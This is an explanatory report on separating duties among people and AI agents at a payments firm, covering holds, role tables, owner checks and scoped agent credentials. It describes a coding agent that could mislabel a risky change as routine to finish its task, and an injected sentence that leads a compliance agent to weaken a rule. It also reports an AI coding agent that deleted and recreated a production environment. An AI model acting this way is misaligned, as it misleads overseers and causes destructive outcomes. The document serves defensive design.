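Late vetoes delay releases. An engineering team may spend three weeks on a change and pass every test, only to learn on release day that compliance objects. By then the team has built other work on top of the change, and customers may be waiting for it. A compliance function that could only comment and block would have little reason to get involved earlier.

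The rule doesn't require Lee to wait until release day, though. ESMA expects business units to consult compliance "in due time", and expects compliance to take part when a firm approves new products or business lines. This appears workable. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic Assessment* (2026) examined a group of investment firms against Article 22 and ESMA's guidelines. The bank was pleased to find that compliance often had a vote on the committee that approves products.

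Voting on a product is closer to making a decision than commenting on it, yet the supervisor evidently did not regard voting as performing the activity. Lee could likewise help decide in the first week whether five years is acceptable at all. The Irish review covered financial products rather than software, and it did not measure whether early involvement speeds up delivery.

Some late holds are unavoidable, such as when a court case begins on the morning of a release. Absences can prolong a hold. Several of the Irish firms lacked robust arrangements for covering compliance staff who were away. In a software team, a similar gap could delay a change for a fortnight because the only person who understands the objection is on holiday. Each function that can place holds therefore needs a named deputy.

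**Specialists who work inside delivery teams catch problems earlier.** A lawyer or compliance expert who sits with the engineers learns how the system works, hears about ideas before anyone writes code, and can fix a small mistake in minutes. Sending the expert back to a separate department, with permission only to comment, seems to lose most of these benefits.

The rule allows nearly everything that makes such a specialist useful. Lee can sit with Dana's team, attend its planning meetings and explain what the law requires, but must stop short of writing and releasing the fix. ESMA wants compliance staff to help operating staff in their daily work, and SEC staff say giving advice does not by itself make someone a supervisor.

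A specialist who shapes a design closely has helped do the work and will be less likely to find fault with it later. A larger firm can have one compliance officer advise the team and another assess the result. If an expert needs to write code, the firm can move that person into engineering. Switching roles from one change to the next, as Clark and Wilson allowed for clerks, would be harder to reconcile with Article 22(3)(d), which covers whole activities rather than individual transactions.

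Small firms lack the staff to separate compliance from operations. At a company of six people, the person who understands the rules may also run the servers. Requiring a separate compliance officer could cost more than the risk justifies.

This objection is right, and EU law allows for it. Under Article 22(4), an investment firm need not keep compliance staff out of the activities they monitor if it can show that the requirement is disproportionate and that its compliance function remains effective. It must review that assessment regularly. ESMA suggests that a firm might qualify if its compliance work does not require a full-time position. Relevant factors include the number of staff, the types of clients and the sophistication of the IT systems. An exempt firm may also combine its legal and compliance functions.

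As conditions of the exemption, ESMA expects the firm to reduce conflicts between a person's tasks as far as possible and to record why it qualifies. The *MiFID Compliance Function Assessment Checklist* (2026), which the Irish law firm Matheson wrote after the central bank's review, prompts boards to ask whether that justification is clearly documented. A small payments firm outside MiFID II could usefully keep the same record.

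Agents do not solve the staffing problem, because a founder who runs a coding agent, a compliance agent and a deployment agent is still one party. The firm would do better to pay an outside compliance adviser for a few hours a month and give that person the authority to place a hold. ESMA allows firms to outsource compliance tasks if they remain responsible for them and check that the provider does them properly.

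**A function that can block releases without being held responsible for delays will block too many.** Lee will be in trouble if the firm breaks the law, but nobody will blame him for a release that came two weeks late, so he has every reason to place a hold whenever he is in doubt. His agent makes this easier because it can examine every change and hold a hundred of them without getting tired. Engineers may respond by hiding changes from compliance or splitting them into pieces too small to attract attention.

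This is the most difficult objection. The usual remedy for bad incentives would be to tie Lee's bonus to the speed of releases, so that delays cost him money too. But Article 22(3)(e) forbids investment firms to pay compliance staff in ways likely to compromise their objectivity, and such a bonus would be an obvious example.

The firm can instead discourage careless holds by requiring each one to state the rule at issue, the part of the change it concerns and the evidence that would resolve it. The agent's holds could also expire after a day unless Lee confirms them. Management also needs a way to override a hold. ESMA assumes that senior managers will sometimes depart from the compliance function's recommendations, in which case the compliance officer documents this and includes it in the compliance reports. A firm can record and report decisions to lift holds in the same way, and give those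 decisions to someone other than the engineer who wants the release.

These measures would probably reduce excessive blocking without eliminating it. Giving Lee deployment access would not help, because he would still face more blame for a breach than for a delay.

### Compliance rules written as code

The boundary between compliance and operations is hardest to draw when compliance staff write rules that software enforces. A policy engine is ordinary software, separate from any language model, that uses fixed rules to allow or refuse actions. Suppose the law requires the payments firm to keep dispute evidence for at least six years. The policy engine could refuse any proposed change that sets a shorter period for those files. Lee knows what the rule should be, but the rule is also part of the system that controls every release.

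Under one arrangement, Lee specifies the rule in plain language and supplies examples with the correct answers. A change that sets six years for dispute evidence must pass, while one that sets five years or removes the setting must fail. One engineer implements the rule, another approves it, and the pipeline tests it against Lee's examples before it takes effect. Lee can read the live rule at any time and place a hold if it is wrong.

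Under the other arrangement, Lee or his agent edits the live rule directly. The rule can then change on the day the law does, and no engineer can misunderstand it. This also prevents a conflict of interest, since engineers would otherwise install the rules that restrict their own work and might be slow to do so.

Direct editing nevertheless brings back the problems the separation was meant to solve. A careless edit could block every release at the firm, including urgent security fixes. A loosened rule could let a forbidden change through, as an override would, but possibly without a record. If Lee's agent can edit the rule, an attacker could plant a sentence in a complaint that leads the agent to weaken the rule shortly before someone proposes a change it would have stopped. Lee would also be operating a control whose effectiveness he is supposed to monitor.

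Liability is another reason to keep compliance officers out of operations. FINRA distinguishes compliance guidelines, which explain the applicable rules and prohibited practices, from supervisory procedures, which ensure that people follow the guidelines. A compliance officer is normally responsible only for the guidelines, and may become a supervisor if the firm asks them to maintain or enforce the procedures. Lee's written specification resembles a guideline, while controlling the live rule looks much more like enforcement.

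A possible compromise is to let Lee tighten live rules but not loosen them, as a tighter rule works rather like a hold. This may suit simple prohibitions, such as a ban on releases to a particular country. It doesn't suit retention periods, because raising the minimum from six years to ten looks stricter but could breach privacy law.

It is a better default for compliance to specify the rules and for engineers to install them, and this need not be slow in an emergency. If the law changes overnight, Lee can hold the affected changes immediately while the engineers update the rule. He can also give them a draft in the policy engine's language, which reduces the risk of misunderstanding. An engineer, preferably from a team that the rule does not restrict, would still have to propose it and take responsibility for how it behaves.

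If Lee has misread the law, his examples will contain the same mistake and the rule will pass every test, so someone else needs to check the specification. Ruth could do this at the payments firm. A larger firm might use its internal auditors, who must remain separate from the compliance function under ESMA's guidelines.

### What Lee's and Ruth's agents may do

Lee's compliance agent can read the code, the test results and the live policy rules. When Dana's coding agent proposes the retention change, the compliance agent finds that the disputes job reads the same number. It comments on the pull request, asks for a list of all affected jobs and places a hold. Dana's coding agent then gives the disputes job a separate setting of six years, and Omar reviews the new revision. The compliance agent could probably have written that line of code itself, but it has no account that allows it to. Lee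 can therefore check the result without having helped write it.

Ruth's legal agent reads the most text from outsiders and the most confidential files, so it needs the tightest limits. It can see a description of each change awaiting release and compare it with the firm's contracts, court cases and promises. Here it finds the promise to the merchant and places a hold that names the merchant's records without explaining the legal dispute. It can't declare the dispute over. If a letter seems to release the firm from its promise, Ruth reads the original and confirms it with the merchant's lawyer before she tells Priya that the records may go.

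## Deciding which role may do what

The payments firm has settled what Lee, Ruth and their agents may do, but not yet what everyone else may do. It records these decisions in a role table, which lists the duties each role, human or agent, may perform. To build the table, the firm lists the outcomes its agents could bring about and ranks them by harm and reversibility. It then identifies the duties involved in each outcome, marks the pairs of duties that must be kept separate, and assigns the roles. Finally, it looks for ways to get around those assignments.

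### Listing what an agent could complete

The list should contain outcomes, such as "customer records older than five years are gone", rather than tools, such as "can edit files". An agent that loses one tool may still be able to produce the same outcome with another. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) worked out in *AuthorityLens* which of 599 outcomes three coding assistants could produce under 13 different settings. One of the assistants, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts direct file editing but keeps the shell, a command line that can also edit files. In planning mode, OpenCode could produce the same 537 outcomes as in its ordinary mode, all without anyone's approval.

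For each agent, the firm then identifies the maximum completed effect, OpenAI's term for the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. Dana's coding agent can open a pull request, but a bad one changes nothing in production until somebody approves and releases it. If the agent could also approve and release its own pull requests, its maximum completed effect would be permanently deleting customer records.

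Some effects never pass through the pipeline. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they go out. The approval comes after the agent has read the records, and the agent may be able to disclose them by another route. A leak should therefore be listed as a possible effect of any agent that can read customer records and send data outside the firm.

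The firm should make the same calculation for each person who controls agents, pooling everything that person's agents can do. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, could complete 53% of the achievable outcomes alone in two restricted modes and needed a reviewer for the rest. The reviewer is the user in one of these modes and another language model in the other, and Chen and colleagues count either as a separate participant. In Full Access mode, Codex could complete all the achievable outcomes alone, although the list of outcomes barely grew.

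That way of counting is sensible for judging how far the assistant could go by mistake, but it doesn't measure what Dana could do on purpose. She directs the assistant, answers its requests for approval and, unless the firm prevents it, chooses the mode. Under the controlling-person rule, she and the assistant are one party, which could complete nearly every outcome in any of the three modes.

### Ranking the outcomes

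OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. A spelling mistake on the firm's help page meets none of these criteria. The retention change probably meets all of them, since the nightly job deletes records permanently and nobody may look for the missing files until a court asks for them. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since the retention change alters only one number and a new page layout might alter 2,000 lines without harming anyone.

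The ranking determines how much separation an outcome needs. *Control 2.8* requires none for an agent that someone builds for personal use. The payments firm might let Dana's coding agent change a test environment freely and require an approver for changes to the help page. It could reserve full separation for changes that delete data, move money or alter anyone's access.

Someone still has to decide each change's rank, and the agent making the change is a bad choice. Dana's coding agent, for example, could label the retention change as routine in order to finish its task. Fixed rules based on the files and settings a change touches are safer, and any change they don't cover should get the strictest treatment.

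### Marking the pairs that must not meet

The seven duties form 21 pairs, many of them harmless. Dana can review her own change, as long as her findings don't count as someone else's review or as an approval. The firm marks the following combinations.

| Kept apart | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and approve | On the same change | Authors would accept their own mistakes |
| Propose and deploy | On the same change | An author could release a version that nobody approved |
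| Approve and deploy | On the same change | One person's bad judgement could take a proposal all the way to production |
| Override and propose, approve, deploy or hold | On the same change | A person could dismiss an objection to their own work, or one function could dismiss another's hold |
| Compliance or legal roles and any role that proposes, approves, deploys or overrides | Always | They would take part in what they check |
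| Internal audit and any other role | Always | Auditors would inspect their own work |

The EU's rules for financial firms would let the same function propose and deploy a change, so a smaller firm could combine the two roles. The payments firm keeps them separate because an author with release access might deploy a revision that Omar never saw.

Separations marked "always" in the table are static, meaning one party may never hold both roles. Those marked "on the same change" are dynamic, meaning one party may hold both roles but may not use both on one change. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) considered static separation too rigid for most purposes because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

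The rule barring compliance from deployment is nevertheless static. Lee may not release the retention change or even a change he has never seen, because any release would involve him in the operations he monitors. The access system can enforce this rule by refusing to put anyone in both the compliance and deployment groups.

The rule that authors can't approve their own changes is dynamic because it applies to each change separately. Omar can approve Dana's change, and she can approve his. A static rule would permanently make each engineer either a writer or an approver, and a startup with three engineers would soon struggle to fill both roles.

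A dynamic rule depends on who has already acted on the change. Simon and Zurko describe a version that forbids a user from acting twice on the same item, but this would stop Dana from correcting her pull request after Omar comments on it. Another version only forbids one user from performing every step, so Dana could propose and approve a change as long as Priya deployed it. Marking the pairs of steps that the same user may not perform on one change avoids both problems.

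Buyers of access software should be careful with the word "dynamic". In role-based access control, people receive permissions through their job roles. For such systems, *Proposed NIST Standard* (Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2001) defines dynamic separation of duties as a limit on the roles a user can activate in one session. For example, a cashier must close the cash drawer before acting as a supervisor.

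Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that barring a person from using two roles in the same session doesn't stop them from finishing a sensitive task alone. The same person could propose a change in one session, log out, and approve it in the next. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard role-based model can't express separation of duties for a particular object, such as a single change, and proposed adding an execution history. A buyer should therefore ask whether the product records who did what to each change.

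Static separation can fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders goods, then loses permission to order and gains permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An engineer who moves to the compliance function could similarly end up checking a change she wrote the week before. The firm can close or reassign her open changes before she moves, or keep a history of who wrote each change and use it to stop her from checking her own.

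### Checking a change by its owners

The dynamic rules reduce to a short check. For any actor a, whether a person or an agent, let own(a) be the controlling person. A human's own value is simply that human. Suppose that actor a performs one duty on a change and actor b performs a duty that conflicts with it. The change passes only if, for every such pair,

own(a) ≠ own(b)

Dana's first attempt at the retention change uses three agents. For the second, she asks Omar to approve it instead.

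| Duty | First attempt | Owner | Second attempt | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Coding agent | Dana | Coding agent | Dana |
| Approve | Review agent | Dana | Omar | Omar |
| Deploy | Deployment agent | Priya | Deployment agent | Priya |

The first attempt involves three different accounts, so a check that compares accounts would pass it. But the owners are Dana, Dana and Priya, and the change fails because Dana owns both the proposing and approving accounts, and those duties conflict. In the second attempt, the owners are Dana, Omar and Priya. The change passes because each of the three pairs of conflicting duties is now split between two owners.

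The idea is older than AI agents. Simon and Zurko recommended grouping all the principals that belong to one user, because duties must be separated between users, "not just principals". Newer systems don't always do this. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for approving the documents that agents may rely on. The system refuses to publish a version if the publishing principal is also the author, and it enforces this in the underlying interface rather than on the screen, where a user might bypass it. But if Dana's two agents are separate principals, the rule as written would let one publish what the other wrote.

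*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure, the authority cut, as the smallest number of signers who, if compromised, could together authorise an action based on a false claim. If any two of three signers can authorise an action, the cut is two. This figure holds only if the signers' credentials are independently controlled and not shared. If Dana controls two of the three signing agents, she can authorise the action alone.

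Passing the check proves only that different people took part. Zhu and colleagues found that a false claim could pass their gate if it had enough valid signatures. Omar could likewise approve the retention change without reading it.

### The role table

The firm can now fill in the table, which includes a director outside engineering to hold the override duty. Engineers may act as developers on some changes and reviewers on others, subject to the check above.

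| Role | Propose | Review | Approve | Deploy | Hold | Override | Inspect records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Dana) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Own changes |
| Reviewer (Omar) | No | Yes | Others' changes | No | Yes | No | Changes under review |
| Release manager (Priya) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Releases |
| Security engineer | Yes | Yes | Others' changes to gates and agent settings | No | Yes | No | Yes |
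| Compliance officer (Lee) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawyer (Ruth) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | For legal matters |
| Internal auditor | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Director outside engineering | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Holds and overrides |
| Coding agent (Dana) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Review agent (Dana) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
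| Deployment agent (Priya) | No | No | No | On Priya's decision | No | No | No |
| Compliance agent (Lee) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal agent (Ruth) | No | Descriptions only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Several of these cells could reasonably have been decided the other way. Omar can place a hold because a conditional approval, like the ones at Bashi AI, doesn't stop a merge.

Priya can't give the approval that lets code merge, which is the one the Approve column refers to. That approval should come from someone who has read the code. Under PCI DSS, management should also approve manually reviewed code before release, and Priya's decision to release can serve as that approval. If she gave both approvals, the firm would depend on her judgement alone to catch a bad change.

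Security engineers may propose changes, because the person who finds a vulnerability is often the best person to fix it, but another engineer must still approve the fix. The EU rule that keeps compliance staff out of the activities they monitor doesn't cover security engineers. They can read the audit trail but shouldn't manage it, since they also help control access.

Lee can place a hold on a change instead of having to approve every release. This lets him stop the same changes without taking part in routine release decisions. He can't override a failed compliance check, even one he believes is wrong, because he would then be letting the change through. He may withdraw a hold he placed himself, but the change still has to pass every gate.

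Whether internal auditors can place holds is the hardest cell to settle. The Barings case is a reason to let them, but they must later judge whether the firm used its holds well, which is awkward if they placed some themselves. At the payments firm, security, compliance and legal staff can all place holds, so an auditor with an urgent concern can go to any of them. At a firm where nobody outside engineering can place a hold, it would be better to let the auditors do so.

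The review agent can't approve Dana's changes because she controls it. An agent with a different owner would pass the check, but that wouldn't show that its judgement is independent enough. Lee's and Ruth's agents can place holds because a hold normally causes nothing worse than a delay, which their owners can end. Ruth's agent can't read the audit trail because it doesn't need to and it handles a lot of text from outsiders. Priya's decision to deploy may cover a single release or a class of routine patches.

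### Comparison with a published table

*Control 2.8*, part of the FSI-AgentGov guidance for financial firms, has a simpler table. Its five roles are developer, reviewer, approver, release manager and platform administrator, and each performs exactly one of five duties. The table has no rows for agents, partly because it covers who may build and release an agent, whereas the payments firm's table covers what people and agents may do to software.

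The published table also has no columns for holds, overrides or inspecting records, and no rows for legal staff or internal audit. The compliance officer appears only in a separate list of responsibilities, which includes "exception approval". If this means letting someone perform two conflicting duties, it is close to an override, a power the payments firm gives to the director instead.

One of the five published duties, configuring the platform, belongs to the administrator. The payments firm's table has no column for this duty because the firm treats a change to a gate or an agent's settings like any other change. One person proposes it, a security engineer approves it and Priya releases it. An administrator who could edit the gates on their own could cancel every other restriction in the table.

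An earlier version of *Control 2.8*, from December 2025, includes a script that flags anyone who belongs to two conflicting groups, such as developers and approvers. The separation is therefore static, so Omar could not write one change and approve a different one. The script compares account identifiers, so it would not flag a conflict if Dana's coding agent were in one group and her review agent in the other.

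That version also describes an approval process that checks "deployer ≠ creator ≠ approvers". Taken literally, this doesn't compare the deployer with the approvers, although the script does compare those two groups. The current version warns that group-based checks may miss service principals, which are identities that software uses to log in and that an agent may well have. The guide therefore advises firms to audit them separately and review their permissions every quarter.

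### Looking for ways round the table

If both Dana and Omar can instruct their company's shared coding agent, the agent has two owners, and own(a) becomes a set of people. The check must require that the author's set of owners and the approver's share no member, so Omar can't approve the agent's changes even when Dana started the task. The firm can relax this rule by recording who directed each task and barring only that person from approving the result, provided Omar can't change the agent's standing instructions by himself.

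A shared administrator causes more trouble, because a person who can reconfigure every agent is one of each agent's owners. Even the version of the retention change that Omar approved would fail, since the administrator could control both the coding agent that proposed it and the deployment agent that released it.

The firm can solve this by requiring two people to agree to any change in an agent's configuration. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to the rules that evaluate agents, so an attacker would have to compromise two distinct human identities to change them. A firm with only one administrator can't do this, but it should at least have someone else read a log of the administrator's actions that the administrator cannot edit.

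Agents can also direct each other. If Priya's deployment agent releases whatever Dana's coding agent tells it to, Dana is in effect one of the deployment agent's owners. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, recommends that no chain of delegation lead from an agent that proposes to one that approves or executes. This rule would prevent Dana from instructing Priya's agent through her own.

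Some coding agents start other agents to do part of the work. Chen and colleagues call the result replication if the new agent can do alone what the first could already do, and separation if the system needs both agents to reach the same outcome. The extra agents they examined in Codex replicated the main assistant's authority. The firm should therefore give every new agent the same owner as the agent that started it.

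*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that extend themselves. The software lets an agent grant permissions to the agents it starts but never to itself. It also supports, but doesn't require, arrangements in which no party both writes a program and runs it.

A senior role can also bypass the table's restrictions, because in many access systems it inherits the permissions of the roles below it. Ferraiolo and colleagues warn that it must then inherit their conflicts too. A head of engineering whose account inherits the permissions of both Dana and Priya could propose and release a change alone, even though nobody assigned those two duties to that role.

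### Permissions that combine

Permissions that each look reasonable can combine into a power that nobody meant to grant. In Kovrr's example, one agent drafts payment instructions, a second checks their format, and a third submits whatever the second has checked. Each permission would pass an access review, but together they let the agents make payments.

Even if the three agents had different owners, the gate would need to confirm that each required duty took place. The owner check only compares whoever approved a payment with whoever proposed it, and here nobody approved the payment. A format check is a review, so it can't substitute for an approval. Likewise, if the payments firm's deployment agent releases every change that passes its tests, those changes have been reviewed but not approved.

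*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that individually authorised actions can together violate a policy covering the whole task. Acciarri and Sullivan, who described the company whose agents paid commissions larger than its margins, recommend testing separation of duties across the full chain of transactions. For the retention change, that chain runs from Dana's request to the nightly job that deletes the records.

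Nobody can do the owner check by reading a list of permissions. Thirty agents form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and whether a combination matters depends on what its members did to a particular change. Software therefore has to run the check on each change, using the people and agents who took part. This is quick because a change involving three actors has only three pairs to check.

The firm should also check in advance whether anyone could complete a sensitive task alone. This is the most important case here and an easy one to check: the firm combines each person's permissions with those of their agents, then sees whether any one combined set contains everything the task needs. Checking whether any group below a chosen size holds all the necessary permissions is harder. Li and colleagues proved that this general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every large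 organisation.

It should repeat this whenever someone changes jobs or an agent's tools change. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data today may gain write access after an update. The agent's role would look the same in the table, but its owner's pool could now contain the one missing permission.

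## Giving each agent its own identity and limited access

The payments firm's systems can apply the role table only to accounts and credentials. If Dana's coding agent logs in with Dana's account, it can do everything Dana can, even if its own row in the table allows less. If Priya's deployment agent logs in as Priya, the release service receives the same login whether she or the agent decided to release the change. Bashi AI had this problem with the agent sessions that used Manji's account.

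Two agents that share an account cause different problems. Suppose Lee's compliance agent and Ruth's legal agent both use an account called "review-bot". The account needs the permissions of both agents, so the legal agent, which reads letters from outsiders, gains access to the audit trail. The owner check lists both Lee and Ruth for every action, so it doesn't show whose agent acted. If a hidden instruction misleads one agent, the firm can't lock that agent out without locking out the other.

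Microsoft warns in July 2026 guidance that shared secrets remove accountability and make access slow to revoke. It adds that an investigation can stall even when logs exist, because nobody decided beforehand whether the agent was acting under its own authority or a user's.

### From registration to a decision

The firm avoids these problems by giving each agent its own identity and granting access in small amounts. With these controls, releasing the retention change through Priya's deployment agent takes five steps.

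The firm first registers the agent, recording its identifier, its purpose and the name of its controlling person, Priya. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one identifier per agent, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that identifiers never be reassigned, so that old records wouldn't point to the wrong agent. The owner check relies on this register, so Priya shouldn't be able to edit it alone.

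Next, the program around the language model, rather than the model itself, proves its identity. Before issuing a credential, the firm's identity service can check where the program is running and whether its software is the approved version. The credential expires soon and works with a cryptographic key that the program holds. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys, which are in effect long-lived passwords for software, because they don't establish who is using them. They also bar the language model from seeing any credentials. A planted sentence could still influence what the agent attempts, but the model would have no credentials to reveal.

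In the third step, Priya chooses a revision in the release system, and the agent receives a credential for that task. OpenAI calls this a task token and ties it to both the running agent and whoever started the work. The agent then exchanges the task token for a narrower one that works only at the release service and for a few minutes. If someone stole the narrower token, they couldn't use it to open the customer database.

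Finally, the release service accepts the request only if the token is current, the token covers this revision and the firm's rules still permit the release. If Lee placed a hold after Priya made her decision, the service should refuse the request even though the token is valid. Microsoft advises that each system check permissions again on every call instead of relying on the software that coordinates the agents.

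### Naming both the agent and the person

The published standard for the exchange in the fourth step is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework that lets a program get limited access to an account without the owner's password. The standard distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. Under impersonation, the deployment agent's token identifies only Priya, so the release service can't tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the token identifies both Priya and the agent.

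To request delegation, the agent submits one token that represents Priya and another that represents itself. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, can then put both names in the new one. In simplified form, the release token contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Priya | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| `act` | Deployment agent | Identifies the party using the token |
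| `aud` | Release service | Names the system that should accept it |
| `scope` | Release this revision | Limits what the agent may do there |
| `exp` | 60 seconds after issue | Sets when the token stops working |

The 60-second lifetime is an example from the standard, which lets each organisation set its own. The standard also makes the agent's own token optional. Without that token, only impersonation is possible. Even with it, the server's settings determine whether both names appear. A firm should therefore inspect a real token before relying on a supplier's claim to support RFC 8693.

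Priya's own token can also list who may act for her, in a field called `may_act`. If Dana's coding agent requests a token to act for Priya, the server can use this list to refuse.

Longer chains are harder to control. If Dana's coding agent passes a task to Priya's deployment agent, the token can list the coding agent as an earlier actor. But under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, and the release service must ignore them when deciding on access. The firm therefore needs another way to stop Dana from instructing Priya's agent through her own, such as a gate that compares the owners of all the agents involved.

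The standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating these chains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, the lack of a consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

Cancelling the task credential may leave the release token working because, according to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel its tokens either. Giving tokens a short lifetime limits the damage if the firm fails to cancel one.

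The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, has no finished standard for agent identity. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, released the third revision of their draft on 6 July 2026. The draft combines existing standards without defining new protocols. It puts the agent's name in a field called `client_id` and the user's in `sub`, and requires the resource to consider both. A firm that mixes this approach with the `act` field will have to make sure all its systems read the agent's name from the right field.

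Several participants supported the draft at a working-group meeting that month, according to the IETF's minutes. One opposed it at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent fits the technical category the draft relies on. By 9 September the group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change considerably. Firms can use token exchange now, but they should be sceptical of any product that claims to follow an IETF standard for agents.

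### Where to set the limits

An agent with its own identity still needs limits on what it can do. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, 2026 guidance from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends different limits for different layers of identity. The broadest is a permission boundary on the role under which the agent's program runs. It caps what the role can do, even if someone later widens the role's ordinary permissions. A session policy then narrows the temporary credential issued for one task, and that credential should last 15 to 60 minutes. When the agent acts for a user, the resource also checks what that user may do.

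An action should succeed only if every layer allows it. If R is the set of actions within the role's ceiling, T the set allowed for the task and U the set allowed to the user, the agent can perform only

R ∩ T ∩ U

Suppose the deployment agent's role can release the records service, the statements service and the help pages. Priya may release the records service, the help pages and the payment ledger, and today's task covers only the records service. The agent can therefore release only the records service. It couldn't release the ledger even if the task included it, because the agent's role doesn't allow it.

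| Layer | Limit on the deployment agent | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Three services, with no power to change permissions | One careless edit to its permissions could give it access to everything |
| Transaction | One revision of one service | A planted instruction could make it release a different service |
| User | Only what Priya may release | A junior colleague could use it to release something they may not |

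An agent acting under its own identity is not limited by a user's permissions, so the other two layers have to be tighter. AWS also suggests restricting credentials by region, network and time of day, which makes them harder to use if stolen.

AWS recommends starting the role with no permissions and using its Access Analyzer to draft a narrow policy from logs of the agent's past activity. This is a sensible start, but the logs may include actions the agent wasn't authorised to take. If the agent wrongly read customer records while the tool was collecting data, the draft policy would let it continue.

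Microsoft also recommends giving each agent a fixed list of approved tools, using different roles or tools for reading and writing, and requiring extra approval for actions such as deleting data or changing privileges. The list restricts little if it includes a general command line, which is how OpenCode could still edit files in its planning mode. Lee's agent should therefore have a tool that only places holds. That tool also needs limited access, because if it logs in as an administrator, it could do far more than the agent's own permissions allow.

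### The Kiro outage

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions does little if those permissions are broad. Broad permissions appear to have contributed to an AWS outage in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system used by customers. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

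Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved in the outage had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require peer review at the time.

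Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. Amazon says the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It also says no customers enquired about the outage, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

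The two accounts differ more on blame than on access. An engineer with the same permissions could presumably have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon suggests. But permissions acceptable for an experienced engineer can be too broad for an agent, which may choose a drastic repair and finish it before anyone objects. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". AWS has not published its internal report, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro used the engineer's own login or a separate role.

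Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review involves a second person, but it doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do once it has access. If Kiro had run under a role whose maximum permissions excluded deleting environments, the engineer's excess permissions would not have let it delete one. Someone could also misconfigure that limit, but then it would take two mistakes at once to cause the same failure.

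### Choosing how much access to give

**Acting as itself or for a user.** Priya's agent carries out her decisions, so it should act for her and stay within her permissions. Lee's agent often checks new changes while he is asleep, so it makes more sense for it to act as itself. Lee is its controlling person either way.

When an agent acts for someone, that person has to authorise the action through a system the agent doesn't control. Under Kasselman and colleagues' draft, if the deployment agent asks Priya for permission in a chat window and she agrees, her answer is not enough by itself. The authorisation server has to issue a grant, for example after she confirms the request on her phone. Otherwise a faulty agent could report that she had agreed when she hadn't.

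Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity permanent but granting extra privileges only for the duration of a task. Standing access, which the agent keeps between tasks, is convenient and often reasonable for reading low-risk information. Granting access for each task leaves less for an attacker to exploit between tasks, but someone or something has to decide on every request, and a person who receives fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

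For actions that change the live system, limiting what a token covers matters more than shortening its life from an hour to a few minutes, because a fast agent can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires. The agent at Bashi AI that merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds could have done so with a single 60-second token. A token valid for only one merge of one revision would have stopped it after the first.

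Microsoft recommends roles that match the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket. Each narrow role is safer, but the number of roles grows quickly. If the payments firm's five agents each had six roles, one per task, someone would have to review 30 roles and work out what they allowed in combination. Broad roles leave fewer to review, but they tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent read access, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant it more access than it needs because redesigning the role would take time.

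AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends both automated scans and human reviews, with more frequent reviews for riskier agents. A scan can find an unused permission, but a person may know that the agent will need it next month. The payments firm could reasonably give each agent one role, with a list of maximum permissions that people can read in a few minutes, and use session policies to narrow those permissions for each task. People would then review five roles and a small set of task templates.

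### The permissions of two agents

Lee's compliance agent needs broad read access and almost no ability to make changes. Priya's deployment agent needs to read little, but it must be able to change production when she decides it should.

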